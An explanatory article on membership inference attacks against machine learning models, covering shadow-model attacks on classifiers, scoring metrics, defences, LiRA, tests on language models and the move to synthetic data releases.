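# Membership inference with shadow models, from classifiers to synthetic data releases

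## What does it mean to infer that a record was used?

A membership inference attack is an attempt to establish whether a particular record was in the data used to build a statistical model. The record usually describes a person, and the attacker usually knows every field in it already, so all that remains to learn is whether it was included. Early attacks used published genome statistics. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) brought the problem to machine learning, and later researchers applied the attack to synthetic data, the artificial records that organisations publish in place of real ones.

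Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients who all have one disease, to work out the right dose of a medicine. An outsider, such as an insurer, has a copy of one patient's record, containing their age, postcode, test results and prescriptions. If the insurer can establish that this record was in the training data, it learns that the patient has the disease. The danger is the same if the hospital publishes a synthetic table modelled on those patients. *Privacy Measurement in Tabular Synthetic Data* (Boudewijn, Panfilo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a synthetic dataset for judging treatments of a rare disease. Anyone who works out that Giovanna was among the real patients behind the dataset learns that she has the disease.

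In these cases, the attacker learns the damaging fact from common knowledge about what kind of people are in the dataset, rather than by filling in a missing value in the record. The disease might not even have its own column, since every row would hold the same value. The harm therefore varies a great deal between datasets. Researchers often test their attacks on a 1% sample of the 2011 census of England and Wales, and membership in that sample would tell an attacker almost nothing about anyone.

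Researchers care about membership even where it is itself harmless, because other attacks rely on it. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) proved that an attacker who can guess a missing field better for people in the training data than for people outside it can also gain an advantage in guessing membership. They had no comparable result for the converse.

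A model can also improve guesses about people who were never in its training data. If a database shows that smoking is associated with heart disease, anyone who sees a person smoke can better guess whether that person has heart disease. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, hold that this should not count as a violation of privacy. Shokri and colleagues add a practical reason. Such a correlation holds for the whole population, so the builder of any useful model cannot prevent the inference. Membership inference concerns only what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone.

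### Models, generators and synthetic tables

Training data are the records an algorithm uses to fit a model. A classifier is a model that sorts records into classes, such as three possible treatments. For each record, it returns a confidence vector, a list of probabilities with one entry per class, such as 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. Companies often let customers send records to a classifier over the internet and receive the confidence vectors.

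A model overfits when it does better on its training records than on new records from the same population. Yeom and colleagues measure this with the generalisation error, which is the average loss on new records minus the average loss on training records, where loss is a number for how wrong a prediction is. If the loss averages 0.40 on new records and 0.10 on training records, the generalisation error is 0.30, and an attacker who sees a very low loss on a record has a reason to suspect that the model was trained on it. Overfitting is enough to make an attack possible, but it is not necessary. Yeom and colleagues constructed a training algorithm that barely overfits but produces models that let an accomplice determine exactly whether a record was in the training set. This construction proves that a small generalisation error does not guarantee safety, but because the algorithm is deliberately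 malicious, it is not evidence that ordinary models leak in this way.

A generator produces records instead of sorting them. *TAPAS* (Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) divides this process into a training step, in which an algorithm fits the generator's parameters to the real data, and a sampling step, in which the generator draws artificial records from the resulting probability distribution. One of the simplest generators counts how often each value occurs in each column and then draws every column independently. A Bayesian network also represents which columns depend on which others. A generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other, learns such dependencies without anyone specifying them. Generators can overfit too, and then the synthetic records cluster more tightly around the training records than the population would warrant. The release is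 the synthetic table that the data holder publishes.

One reason to publish synthetic data is to let researchers prepare before they have access to the real records. Health Data Insight's *Background* describes the Simulacrum, a public collection of synthetic cancer patients that imitates records held by England's National Disease Registration Service. Researchers must apply for a specific release of the real data, and it is hard to know what to request without seeing the data first. The Simulacrum lets them learn how the tables fit together, form hypotheses and write their code in advance. Its makers warn against drawing epidemiological or clinical conclusions from it alone.

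They also state that the artificial records contain no real patient information and so "cannot be used to identify a real person". Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, dispute this common inference from "artificial" to "safe" in general, because a table can contain traces of a person even if none of its rows is that person's record. Everyone whose records were used to build the Simulacrum had a tumour diagnosis, so membership would be sensitive there. Whether a given table leaks membership has to be tested by experiment.

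Another motive is legal. *Synthetic is all you need* (Guépin, Meeus and colleagues, 2023) points out that truly anonymous synthetic data would fall outside the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which helps to explain the interest from finance, healthcare and research. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, put a new draft test of anonymity out for consultation. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) define data as anonymous if they do not relate to an identified or identifiable person. According to PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data*, membership inference can by itself breach one of the draft's criteria, "No Inference". A prediction about a loan applicant that follows from general patterns in old loan data does not breach it. If the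 final text keeps this position, a successful attack will count directly against a holder's claim that a release is anonymous.

### The membership game

Researchers measure such attacks by staging them as a game between an attacker and a challenger, who plays the data holder. Stadler and colleagues use the following version for synthetic data.

1. The attacker picks a target record.
2. The challenger draws all but one of the training records at random from the population.
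3. The challenger tosses a fair coin. On heads the target record fills the last place; on tails a random other record does.
4. The challenger trains a generator on the completed dataset and samples a synthetic table from it.
5. The attacker studies the table and guesses how the coin fell.

The random substitute in step 3 keeps the dataset the same size either way, so its two possible versions differ in only one record. Because the coin is fair, an attacker who ignores the table wins half the time, and any success above that rate comes from the release.

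In some rounds, Stadler and colleagues have the challenger hand over the real data instead of the synthetic table, and the attacker wins by looking up the target. They measure the privacy gained by publishing the synthetic table as the drop in the attacker's success from real to synthetic data.

Yeom and colleagues use a different game for models in general, in which the challenger trains the model first, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training data or a fresh one from the population. This measures the average risk over many people. The game with a chosen target, repeated with new datasets, measures the risk to one particular person, which is more useful if some people are much easier to detect than others.

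### Scoring the guesses

Take 200 rounds of the game, with invented results.

| | Attacker guesses "in" | Attacker guesses "out" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target was in the training data | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Target was not in the training data | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of members that the attacker recognises, here 60 out of 100, or 0.60. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly calls members, 20 out of 100, or 0.20. Precision is the share of "in" guesses that are right, 60 out of 80, or 0.75. Accuracy is the share of all guesses that are right, 140 out of 200, or 0.70.

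Membership advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so an attacker with rates of 0.60 and 0.20 has an advantage of 0.40. If a fair coin decides whether the record is a member, the advantage equals twice the attacker's accuracy minus one. It is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right.

Most attacks produce a score rather than a yes or no, and the attacker guesses "in" whenever the score passes some threshold. A stricter threshold lowers both the true and the false positive rate. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the attack scores a random "in" case above a random "out" case, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If the attacker in the table has only the two scores "in" and "out", its AUC is 0.70.

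Precision depends on how common members are, which the game fixes artificially. If the same attacker is given 10,000 people, of whom 100 are members, then at the same rates it correctly identifies 60 members and raises 1,980 false alarms. Precision drops from 75% to about 3%. In *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2020) raised this objection to early work on neural networks. Researchers had reported accuracy, precision and recall but left out a high rate of false alarms, even though most people in real life are non-members. Rezaei and Liu concluded that the attacks were fundamentally impractical.

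That verdict is fair for an attack that does slightly better than chance on everyone, but not for one that is almost never wrong about a few people. Average accuracy cannot distinguish the two. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two imaginary attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for the rest. The other is right 50.05% of the time about any given user. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but the first completely violates the privacy of one user in a thousand, while the second is useless.

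The same thing happens with real models, in the opposite direction. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier and attacked it with the simplest rule available, guessing that an image was in the training set when the classifier's loss on it was low. The rule was 60% accurate overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attacker should be surest of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it correctly labeled every image a non-member. So the attack could identify non-members with confidence, but not members. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, and by that measure the simple rule scored zero.

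### What the attacker can see and do

An attack's success means little unless we know what the attacker had access to, and the usual terms can be misleading. "Black-box" always implies that the attacker cannot see the trained model's parameters, but what the attacker can do differs from paper to paper.

Shokri and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who can submit any record to a trained classifier and read the confidence vector. Houssiau and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows the generator's training algorithm exactly and can run it on datasets of their own. This attacker does not need access to the holder's trained generator, but can build imitations of it, called shadow models, whose training records they know. Guépin and colleagues use it for an attacker who can draw as many extra records as they like from the holder's trained generator, as might happen if a customer needed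 more synthetic records than the original dataset had real ones.

These powers are not interchangeable. Running the algorithm on one's own data gives control over who is in and who is out. Drawing more samples gives a sharper picture of one trained generator whose members remain unknown. (Guépin and colleagues let their attacker know the training algorithm as well.)

Some authors use "black-box" even more loosely, so the word alone is not enough to compare two results. Byun, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Risk In Context*, call an attacker black-box if they have only the release. The "pure black-box" attacker in *MIA-EPT* (2025) cannot query the generator but knows its architecture and has reference data, meaning records from the same population as the training data.

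With white-box access, the attacker also has the trained parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. A no-box attacker has the release but no knowledge of the generator that made it, and may or may not have reference data.

Researchers disagree about how much knowledge to assume an attacker has. Ward, Wang and Cheng (2026), in *Finding Connections*, argue that no-box access fits real releases best, because data holders seldom disclose their generators, and they consider the practical relevance of stronger attacks less clear. Houssiau and colleagues regard full knowledge of the algorithm as the assumption consistent with good security practice. Under that practice, protection should not depend on keeping the method secret, since methods leak and much of the software is public. A data holder deciding what to promise patients should assume that the attacker knows the algorithm. But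 a court asking whether data are anonymous under the GDPR has to consider the means "reasonably likely to be used", and there the attacker with no-box access may matter more.

### Differential privacy

Experiments can only try the attacks that somebody has thought of. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that covers all of them. Let M be a randomised procedure, such as training a generator, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

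Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Differential privacy limits how much changing any one person's record can change the probability of any output. The number ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and a smaller ε makes it tighter. The two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most about 1.11 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.72 at ε = 1. The two worlds of the membership game are datasets that differ in one record, so the definition applies directly to the attack.

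Dwork and colleagues introduced the condition as ε-indistinguishability and showed how to meet it by adding random noise to a database's answers. The noise reduces accuracy, and NIST, the US standards agency, notes that small groups may need more noise because they stand out. Many generators satisfy a looser version, which adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side. Definitions also vary in whether "differ in one record" means replacing a record or adding or removing one, so two values of ε are not always comparable.

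Boudewijn and colleagues stress that differential privacy is a property of the procedure, not of any particular table. Nobody can therefore confirm it by inspecting a release. The guarantee extends to everything made from the procedure's output, so if the training step is differentially private, every synthetic table sampled from the trained generator has at least the same protection, however many tables the holder draws.

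## How does the shadow-model attack on classifiers work, and what did it find?

An attacker who sends a target record to a classifier gets back a confidence vector. A confidence of 0.97 in the correct class may mean that the model was trained on the record, or only that the record is easy to classify. To tell which, the attacker needs examples of how such a model responds to records it was trained on (members) and records it wasn't (non-members), but the data holder won't supply them. Shokri and colleagues got these examples from shadow models, whose training records the attacker chooses. With enough labelled examples, the attacker can train a second classifier, the attack classifier, to recognise a member from its confidence vector.

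Besides query access, the attacker needs the target record's true class and a way to train models roughly as the holder did. An attacker who knows the architecture and the training algorithm can copy both. If the holder used a commercial service that hides them, the attacker can use the same service to train the shadow models.

### One record, step by step

One of the experiments used shopping histories from a public data science competition. Each record shows which of 600 products one person bought. Shokri and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the shoppers into 100 purchase styles, then trained a classifier on 10,000 of the records to predict a shopper's style from their purchases. Suppose the attacker has the record of a shopper in style 37 and wants to know whether the classifier was trained on it.

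The attacker starts by training 20 shadow models, each on the records of 10,000 other shoppers. The shadow models may share training records with each other, but not with the attacked model. This makes the test harder, because overlap with the attacked model's training data would help the attacker.

Next, the attacker sends each shadow model its 10,000 training records, plus 10,000 records that were not in its training set. They label the confidence vectors from the training records "in" and the others "out". Twenty models produce 400,000 labelled vectors.

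How a model spreads its confidence depends heavily on the class, so the attacker sorts the vectors by each record's true class and trains a separate attack classifier for each one. The classifier for style 37 gets about 4,000 vectors if the classes are similar in size. A small neural network with a single hidden layer is enough. It typically learns to recognize members by vectors with nearly all the probability on the right class, and non-members by a flatter spread or a wrong answer.

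Finally, the attacker sends the shopper's record to the real model. Suppose the model returns 0.97 for style 37 and spreads the remaining 0.03 over the other styles. The attacker passes this vector to the attack classifier for style 37, which estimates the probability that the record is a member. If the shadow models mostly produced such vectors for their own training records, the estimate will be high and the attacker will guess "in".

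This last step takes one query to the attacked model, and the attacker can reuse the same attack classifiers for every other shopper. But the attack classifier has learned what members of style 37 look like in general, and nothing specific to this shopper.

### Finding data for the shadow models

The attacker in this example has many real records from the same population as the target model's training data. Shokri and colleagues also tested attackers who had less.

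An attacker with no data can generate some by hill-climbing on the attacked model's confidence. They pick a class, create a random shopping record, and query the model for the probability that the record belongs to that class. They then change 128 randomly chosen entries and query again, keeping the new version unless the confidence has dropped. After ten failures in a row, they halve the number of changes, down to a minimum of four, to make the search finer. Once the model ranks the chosen class first with a confidence above 0.2, the attacker accepts the record as synthetic data with a probability equal to that confidence, and otherwise continues searching. The reasoning is that records the model classifies confidently should resemble the ones it trained on.

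Shokri and colleagues made 30,000 finished records. Each took an average of 156 queries to the attacked model, for a total of nearly 4.7 million.

An attacker who knows how popular each product is, but not which products people buy together, can generate artificial records by drawing each entry independently from these marginal frequencies. This requires no queries. The table compares both kinds of artificial data with real data in attacks on a model that Google's service trained on the purchase records.

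| Shadow data | Shadow models | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 20 | 0.935 | 0.994 | 0.07 |
| Hill-climbing | 8 | 0.896 | 0.526 | 0.06 |
| Marginal frequencies | 20 | 0.795 | 0.991 | 0.26 |

The false positive rates follow from the other two scores, because the tests used equal numbers of members and non-members. As a substitute for real records, hill-climbing gave higher precision than the marginal frequencies, but it missed nearly half of the members. Its membership advantage was only about 0.47, against 0.74 for the marginal frequencies and 0.92 for real records. It did worst on rare purchase styles. Its precision fell below 0.1 in a few classes that each had less than 0.6% of the training records, because the model had learned too little about these shoppers for the search to find realistic records. Using fewer shadow models may also have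 worsened its results.

The researchers added noise to real data to simulate an attacker whose records come from a slightly different population. The target model was trained on the places that people in Bangkok had visited, according to their check-ins on the social network Foursquare. The attack's precision was 0.678 with clean shadow data, 0.666 with 10% of the entries randomised, and 0.613 with 20% randomised.

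Surprisingly, marginal frequencies work even though shoppers generated this way have no coherent tastes. The attack classifier seems to learn a pattern in how models respond to their training records, and that pattern depends only loosely on what the records contain.

### Results on commercial services

The main experiments attacked models built by Google Prediction API and Amazon ML, services that trained classifiers on data that customers uploaded. Both services received the same 10,000 purchase records in 100 classes. Shokri and colleagues tested the attack on equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would give a precision of 0.5. In the median class, precision was 0.94 against the Google model, 0.74 against an Amazon model trained with default settings, and 0.84 against a second Amazon model trained with more passes over the data. Recall was close to 1 in every case.

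They also attacked a Google model that predicted which of 100 main procedures a Texas hospital patient had undergone. With ten shadow models, the attack's overall precision was 0.657, and it exceeded 0.85 for more than 20 of the procedures.

The scores that made the attack famous come from balanced tests, in which half the candidates were members. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, the attack's precision on Google's purchase model would fall from 94% to about 13%. Many of the attacked models were also poor by later standards. The Google model identified the purchase style correctly for only 66% of new shoppers. The researchers reported near-perfect precision against image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small pictures in 100 categories, but even the classifier with the most training data labelled only 20% of new pictures correctly.

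### Is overfitting the cause?

The attack failed completely on some models. The next table covers Google-trained models only, and its "gap" is training accuracy minus test accuracy.

| Data | Classes | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 2 | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.015 | 0.505 |
| Purchases | 10 | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.133 | 0.550 |
| Purchases | 20 | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.219 | 0.590 |
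| Purchases | 50 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.307 | 0.860 |
| Purchases | 100 | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.340 | 0.935 |
| Locations | 30 | 1.000 | 0.673 | 0.327 | 0.678 |
| Texas hospital stays | 100 | 0.668 | 0.517 | 0.151 | 0.657 |
| Adult (census income) | 2 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.006 | 0.503 |

On the purchase data, the attack's precision rises from chance with two classes to 0.935 with a hundred. Shokri and colleagues explain that a model with more classes has to learn more distinctive features of its records, and that a longer confidence vector gives the attacker more information. On the Adult data, where the model only predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 a year, the two confidences add up to 1, so the second tells the attacker nothing new.

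The explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot isolate it. As the number of classes grows, the gap widens, but the same 10,000 records are also divided among more classes. The average falls from about 5,000 records per class to about 100, so overfitting alone could produce much of the trend.

The gap between training and test accuracy does not fully explain the leakage. The location model and the 50-class purchase model have similar gaps, but the attack's precision was 0.678 on the location model and 0.860 on the purchase model. The comparison between services is stronger evidence because those models were trained on identical data. Google's model had the smallest gap, at 0.34 compared with 0.47 and 0.50 for the two Amazon models, yet it leaked the most. Shokri and colleagues concluded that a model's type and structure also matter, but they could not identify which features were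 responsible because neither service disclosed what it had built. The comparison still adds to the evidence from Yeom and colleagues' deliberately malicious algorithm, because it involved ordinary commercial models.

### The first defences

Shokri and colleagues then tested defences against their attack on neural networks they had trained themselves. Some of the defences change only the model's output. The model can return only the top class's confidence, round its confidences, or flatten them by raising a setting called the temperature. The most drastic option is to return only a label.

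L2 regularisation changes the training instead. It adds a penalty to the loss, equal to a constant λ times the sum of the squared parameters, which discourages the network from fitting individual records too closely.

| Defence | Purchases: test accuracy | Purchases: attack accuracy | Hospital: test accuracy | Hospital: attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Top class only, with confidence | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
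| Confidences rounded to one digit | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Temperature of 20 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Label only | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| L2, λ = 0.001 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| L2, strongest setting | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

Hiding or blurring the confidences did little to stop the attack. Even when the model returned only a label, the attacker did well above chance, which Shokri and colleagues attributed to the model making different mistakes on members and non-members. But the label-only attack may simply have detected the model's tendency to be right about its own training data. If a model labels all its training records correctly and 66% of new ones, an attacker who guesses "in" whenever the label is right will have a precision of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.67. The measured values were 0.60 and 0.66.

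Regularisation worked better. At a moderate strength (λ = 0.001), it made the purchase model more accurate on new shoppers and the attack less accurate. The strongest setting reduced the attack's accuracy almost to chance, but it also severely reduced the accuracy of the hospital model. Shokri and colleagues noted that differential privacy would protect against the attack by design but would probably make the model less accurate. They did not test it.

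### One shadow model, or none

Training 20 models to attack one is expensive, particularly if a commercial service charges for each. In *ML-Leaks*, Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2019) simplified the attack to see which parts were necessary. They used one shadow model and one attack classifier for all classes, and gave the classifier only the three highest confidences. Against a CIFAR-100 model, this attack had a precision and recall of 0.95, compared with 0.95 and 0.94 for the original design, which used ten shadow models and a hundred attack classifiers. On the purchase data with 100 classes, the simplified attack reached a precision of 0.89 against a local model and 0.90 against one from Google's service, which Google retired in April 2018.

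The shadow model did not have to match the target model closely. When Salem and colleagues halved its hidden units, batch size and regularisation, precision on the purchase data fell only to 0.86. Using the wrong type of classifier did not work well. Salem and colleagues suggested that an attacker who does not know the right type train one shadow model of each common type and pool the results, which worked almost as well as knowing the right type.

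Salem and colleagues next tested an attacker who has no data resembling the target's training data. They trained the shadow model on messages from internet newsgroups and used it to attack the CIFAR-100 image classifier, with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.93. Such a shadow model only supplies examples of how confidences differ between training records and new ones, without usefully imitating the target. The method failed between some pairs of datasets, such as handwritten digits and the ten-class purchase data, where members and non-members did not form clear clusters. Where it works, the attacker does not need the hill-climbing procedure, which Salem and colleagues criticised as expensive, easy for the service to notice, and usable only on records made up of yes-or-no fields.

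Their last attacker has no shadow model. It sends the target model 1,000 random inputs, such as images of pure noise, as stand-ins for non-members, and records the highest confidence score the model returns for each. It sets a threshold that only the top tenth of these scores exceed, and guesses that any real record scoring above it was in the training data. On most datasets, the results were only slightly worse than with a shadow model.

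Against these targets, shadow models add very little to what an attack can do without them. The CIFAR-100 model was about 78 percentage points more accurate on its training images than on new ones, and when a model overfits that much, almost any measure of confidence will separate members from non-members. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that randomly removes connections during training, cut the attack's precision from 0.95 to 0.61, while the model's test accuracy only dropped from 0.22 to 0.21. To learn whether shadow models were worth training, researchers needed better targets and a stricter way of scoring attacks.

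### A separate test for every record

Carlini and colleagues re-ran the attack of Shokri and colleagues with 256 shadow models, against image classifiers trained with modern methods. On CIFAR-10, the ten-category version of the benchmark, the attack was right 59.6% of the time. But when they set the threshold to keep the false positive rate at 0.1%, it found only 0.3% of members on CIFAR-10 and 1.6% on CIFAR-100.

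The attack is weak because it treats all records of a class alike. Some images are so typical that any decent model will classify them confidently, whether or not it trained on them. Others are so odd that a model will only get them right if they were in its training data. High confidence is therefore strong evidence of membership only when the image is odd, and no evidence when it is typical.

Their likelihood ratio attack, known as LiRA, therefore uses the shadow models to build a separate test for each record. The attacker trains them on random halves of a dataset, so that every record is a member for half of the models and a non-member for the rest. For one target record, the attacker collects the confidence p that each shadow model gives to the correct class, and rescales it:

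φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

Raw confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, and the rescaling spreads them into something close to a bell curve. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the scores from models that trained on the record, with mean μ_in and variance σ²_in, and another to the scores from models that did not. They then query the attacked model, rescale its confidence in the same way, and compute

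Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out),

where N is the height of the normal curve at the observed score. A large Λ means that the score is much more typical of members.

Suppose the attacked model gives two records the same confidence, 0.98, which rescales to about 3.9. On the first, an unusual record, the shadow models' rescaled confidence averages 4 when they have trained on it and 1 when they have not, with a variance of 1 in both cases, so Λ is about 65. On the second, an easy record, the averages are 4.2 and 3.8 with the same variance, so Λ is just under 1 and the attacker learns almost nothing. An attack with a single threshold on confidence would treat the two records identically.

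The likelihood ratio is a principled choice because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false positive rate detects more members than one that sets a threshold on the true ratio. LiRA only approximates this ratio, since it reduces the whole model to one score and assumes that scores follow bell curves. But this assumption helps an attacker estimate very low false positive rates. Counting how many of 256 shadow models exceed some score cannot measure a rate of one in a thousand, whereas a fitted curve extends to scores that none of the shadow models produced.

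At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10, 28 times as many as the original attack, and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, 17 times as many. Average accuracy rose only from 59.6% to 63.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.5% to 82.6% on CIFAR-100. Carlini and colleagues also tested LiRA on the two datasets from the earlier work, where it found 4.1% of members in the purchase data and 33.2% in the Texas hospital data. They thought both datasets were too simple to support general lessons and put the results in an appendix.

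The version described so far is called online LiRA, because the attacker must train new models once they know the target record. Offline LiRA uses only shadow models that have never trained on that record, so the attacker can train them in advance. It tests whether the attacked model's confidence on the record is unusually high for a non-member. At the same false positive rate, the offline attack detected at most a fifth fewer members than the online one.

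Carlini and colleagues also tested how much the attacker has to know. The attack worked equally well when the shadow data didn't overlap with the holder's data, but it found fewer members when the shadow images came from a different source. When they attacked public CIFAR-10 models other people had trained, using shadow models with the wrong architecture lowered the detection rate only from about 5% to 4%.

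To study overfitting, the LiRA researchers varied the architecture, optimiser and training images, which Shokri and colleagues could not do. Models with larger gaps between training and test accuracy tended to leak more, but some models with identical gaps differed a hundredfold in how many members LiRA could find. The attack was also much more effective on unusual records. Images that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled before training were far easier to detect than ordinary ones.

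### Does the attack survive realistic conditions?

LiRA remains the main benchmark for attacks that use shadow models, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026). Much of the later work aims to reduce the computation it requires. The RMIA attack replaces most of the shadow models by comparing the target record with many other records from the population. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes RMIA as comparably powerful, but still considers the need to retrain models the main obstacle to routine privacy audits. Other work aims to improve the test itself, such as *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026), which combines a Gaussian likelihood ratio with calibration against the population. It reports detecting over 25% more members than strong rival attacks at low false positive rates.

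In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) asked whether LiRA's results depend on conditions that favour the attacker. They first reproduced the original training recipe, then improved it as a company deploying a model might. They added stronger measures against overfitting and, for images, started from a network already trained on a large public collection (transfer learning). They gave the attacker 256 shadow models throughout.

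| Model | Test accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original recipe | 93.6% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10, less overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10, with transfer learning too | 97.0% | 0.5% |
| Purchases, original recipe | 94.9% | 4.5% |
| Purchases, less overfitting | 93.2% | 0.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the better models were also more private. The experiment shows why the gap in accuracy is a poor guide to leakage. The original CIFAR-10 model was only six percentage points more accurate on training images than on new ones, but its average loss was 71 times as high on new images as on training images. It classified most of the new images correctly, but with much less confidence. After the first round of improvements, the loss on new images was less than twice that on training images.

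On the purchase data, the model trained with the original recipe classified about 95% of new shoppers correctly, compared with 66% for the Google model on which Shokri and colleagues got their early attack scores. This was no doubt partly because the newer model trained on roughly ten times as many records. Even with a far stronger attack, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues could confidently identify only a few members in a hundred, and fewer than one in a hundred after regularisation.

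Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues also changed how the attacker sets the threshold. Earlier evaluations usually chose it by looking at the attacked model's scores for known members and non-members, which a real attacker cannot do. When they derived it from the shadow models instead, the false positive rate became hard to control. On the less overfitted CIFAR-10 model, they aimed for a rate of 0.001% and got 0.033% on average, with wide variation. The attack's precision on that model is 91% if one candidate in ten is a member, and 67% if one in a hundred is. They argue that figures like 67% leave people room to deny that they were in the data. That may be enough in court, but an insurer might well act on a suspicion about a customer that has risen from 1% to 67%.

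When Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues repeated the whole attack with new random seeds, it flagged substantially different sets of records each time at the strictest thresholds. An auditor therefore cannot rely on one run to list the people who need protection. The ranking of records from most to least exposed was steadier.

A companion survey, *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026), examined 13 published attacks across 61 combinations of attack and dataset. It could determine the gap between training and test accuracy for 37 of these combinations, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points in 27. No attack met all the survey's conditions for a real threat, which were that the model is not overfitted and has close to state-of-the-art accuracy, and that the attack needs only moderate resources and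 reaches at least 95% precision when a tenth of the candidates are members.

The finding about overfitted targets is a serious criticism of the field. The condition on computation is less convincing, because Jebreel and colleagues class any attack that needs two or more extra models as computationally demanding, whatever the models' size. Carlini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model in six minutes, so training 256 of them one after another would take little more than a day.

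Jebreel and colleagues also make an argument that applies to every attack. They say an attacker cannot be certain that a matching record belongs to a particular person unless the training data cover an entire population, because someone else might share the same details. If the data do cover everyone, membership is already known. This argument is convincing when the attacker knows only a few common facts about a person, but much less so when they hold the person's full hospital record, with a combination of dates, diagnoses and procedures that probably fits nobody else.

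Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) found in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that the usual way of training shadow models overstates how much membership information a model leaks. Because fresh data is usually limited, researchers draw every shadow training set from one fixed pool, typically taking half of it each time. The sets overlap, so the shadow models resemble each other more than models trained on independent samples would. Their scores therefore vary too little, which makes members and non-members look easier to separate than they are. Drawing half the pool halves the variance that comes from the choice of data. If that were the only source of variation, a true AUC of 0.70 would appear as 0.77.

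Some people can be almost completely exposed even when the average detection rate is low. Jälkö and colleagues cite an experiment by Aerni and colleagues (2024) in which, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack detected 4% of members on average but detected one record 99.9% of the time.

### Language models

Shadow models are much harder to use against large language models, because training even one imitation takes more computing power than most attackers have. Researchers had therefore used either weak attacks that need no shadow models or strong attacks on very small models. The weak attacks often did no better than guessing. Some studies reported an AUC of around 0.8, but their non-members were texts written after the model was trained, so the attack could succeed by recognising newer writing. Nobody knew whether stronger attacks would work or whether language models were hard to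 attack.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, settled this by training over 4,000 models with the design of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and each trained on up to 50 million texts from the web. Each attack used LiRA with 128 shadow models. The researchers had also tried RMIA and found it less effective here.

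When the models trained in the usual way, with one pass through an amount of text suited to their size, LiRA did only modestly better than guessing. Its AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, with no steady trend with model size. More shadow models would not have helped much, since doubling them from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%. Hayes and colleagues drew their training sets as halves of a fixed pool, so if the bias that Jälkö and colleagues describe applies here, these scores are somewhat too high.

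Training on the same text repeatedly made the models more vulnerable. The attack's AUC was 0.744 against a model trained twice on half of the text, compared with 0.620 against one trained once on all of it. Against another model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Larger models also leaked more when the amount of text stayed the same.

The guesses about individual texts were unstable. For many texts in the training data, LiRA had close to a 50% chance of recognising them as members, and retraining the model with a different random seed could reverse its guess. Longer texts and those the model had processed late in training were easier to detect.

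Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the texts LiRA detects are the ones a model can reproduce. They took the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, of which 713 were members, and estimated how likely the model was to continue each one word for word from its opening. For the member most at risk, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of seeing the continuation. So an attacker can find evidence that a text was in the training data even when the model is extremely unlikely to repeat it.

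## How was the attack adapted to generators of synthetic data?

An attacker can send the target record to a classifier and read the confidence vector, but a published synthetic table can't be queried this way. The attacker has only the synthetic records, probably none of which matches the target, and must infer from them whether the target was among the thousand or more real records used to train the generator.

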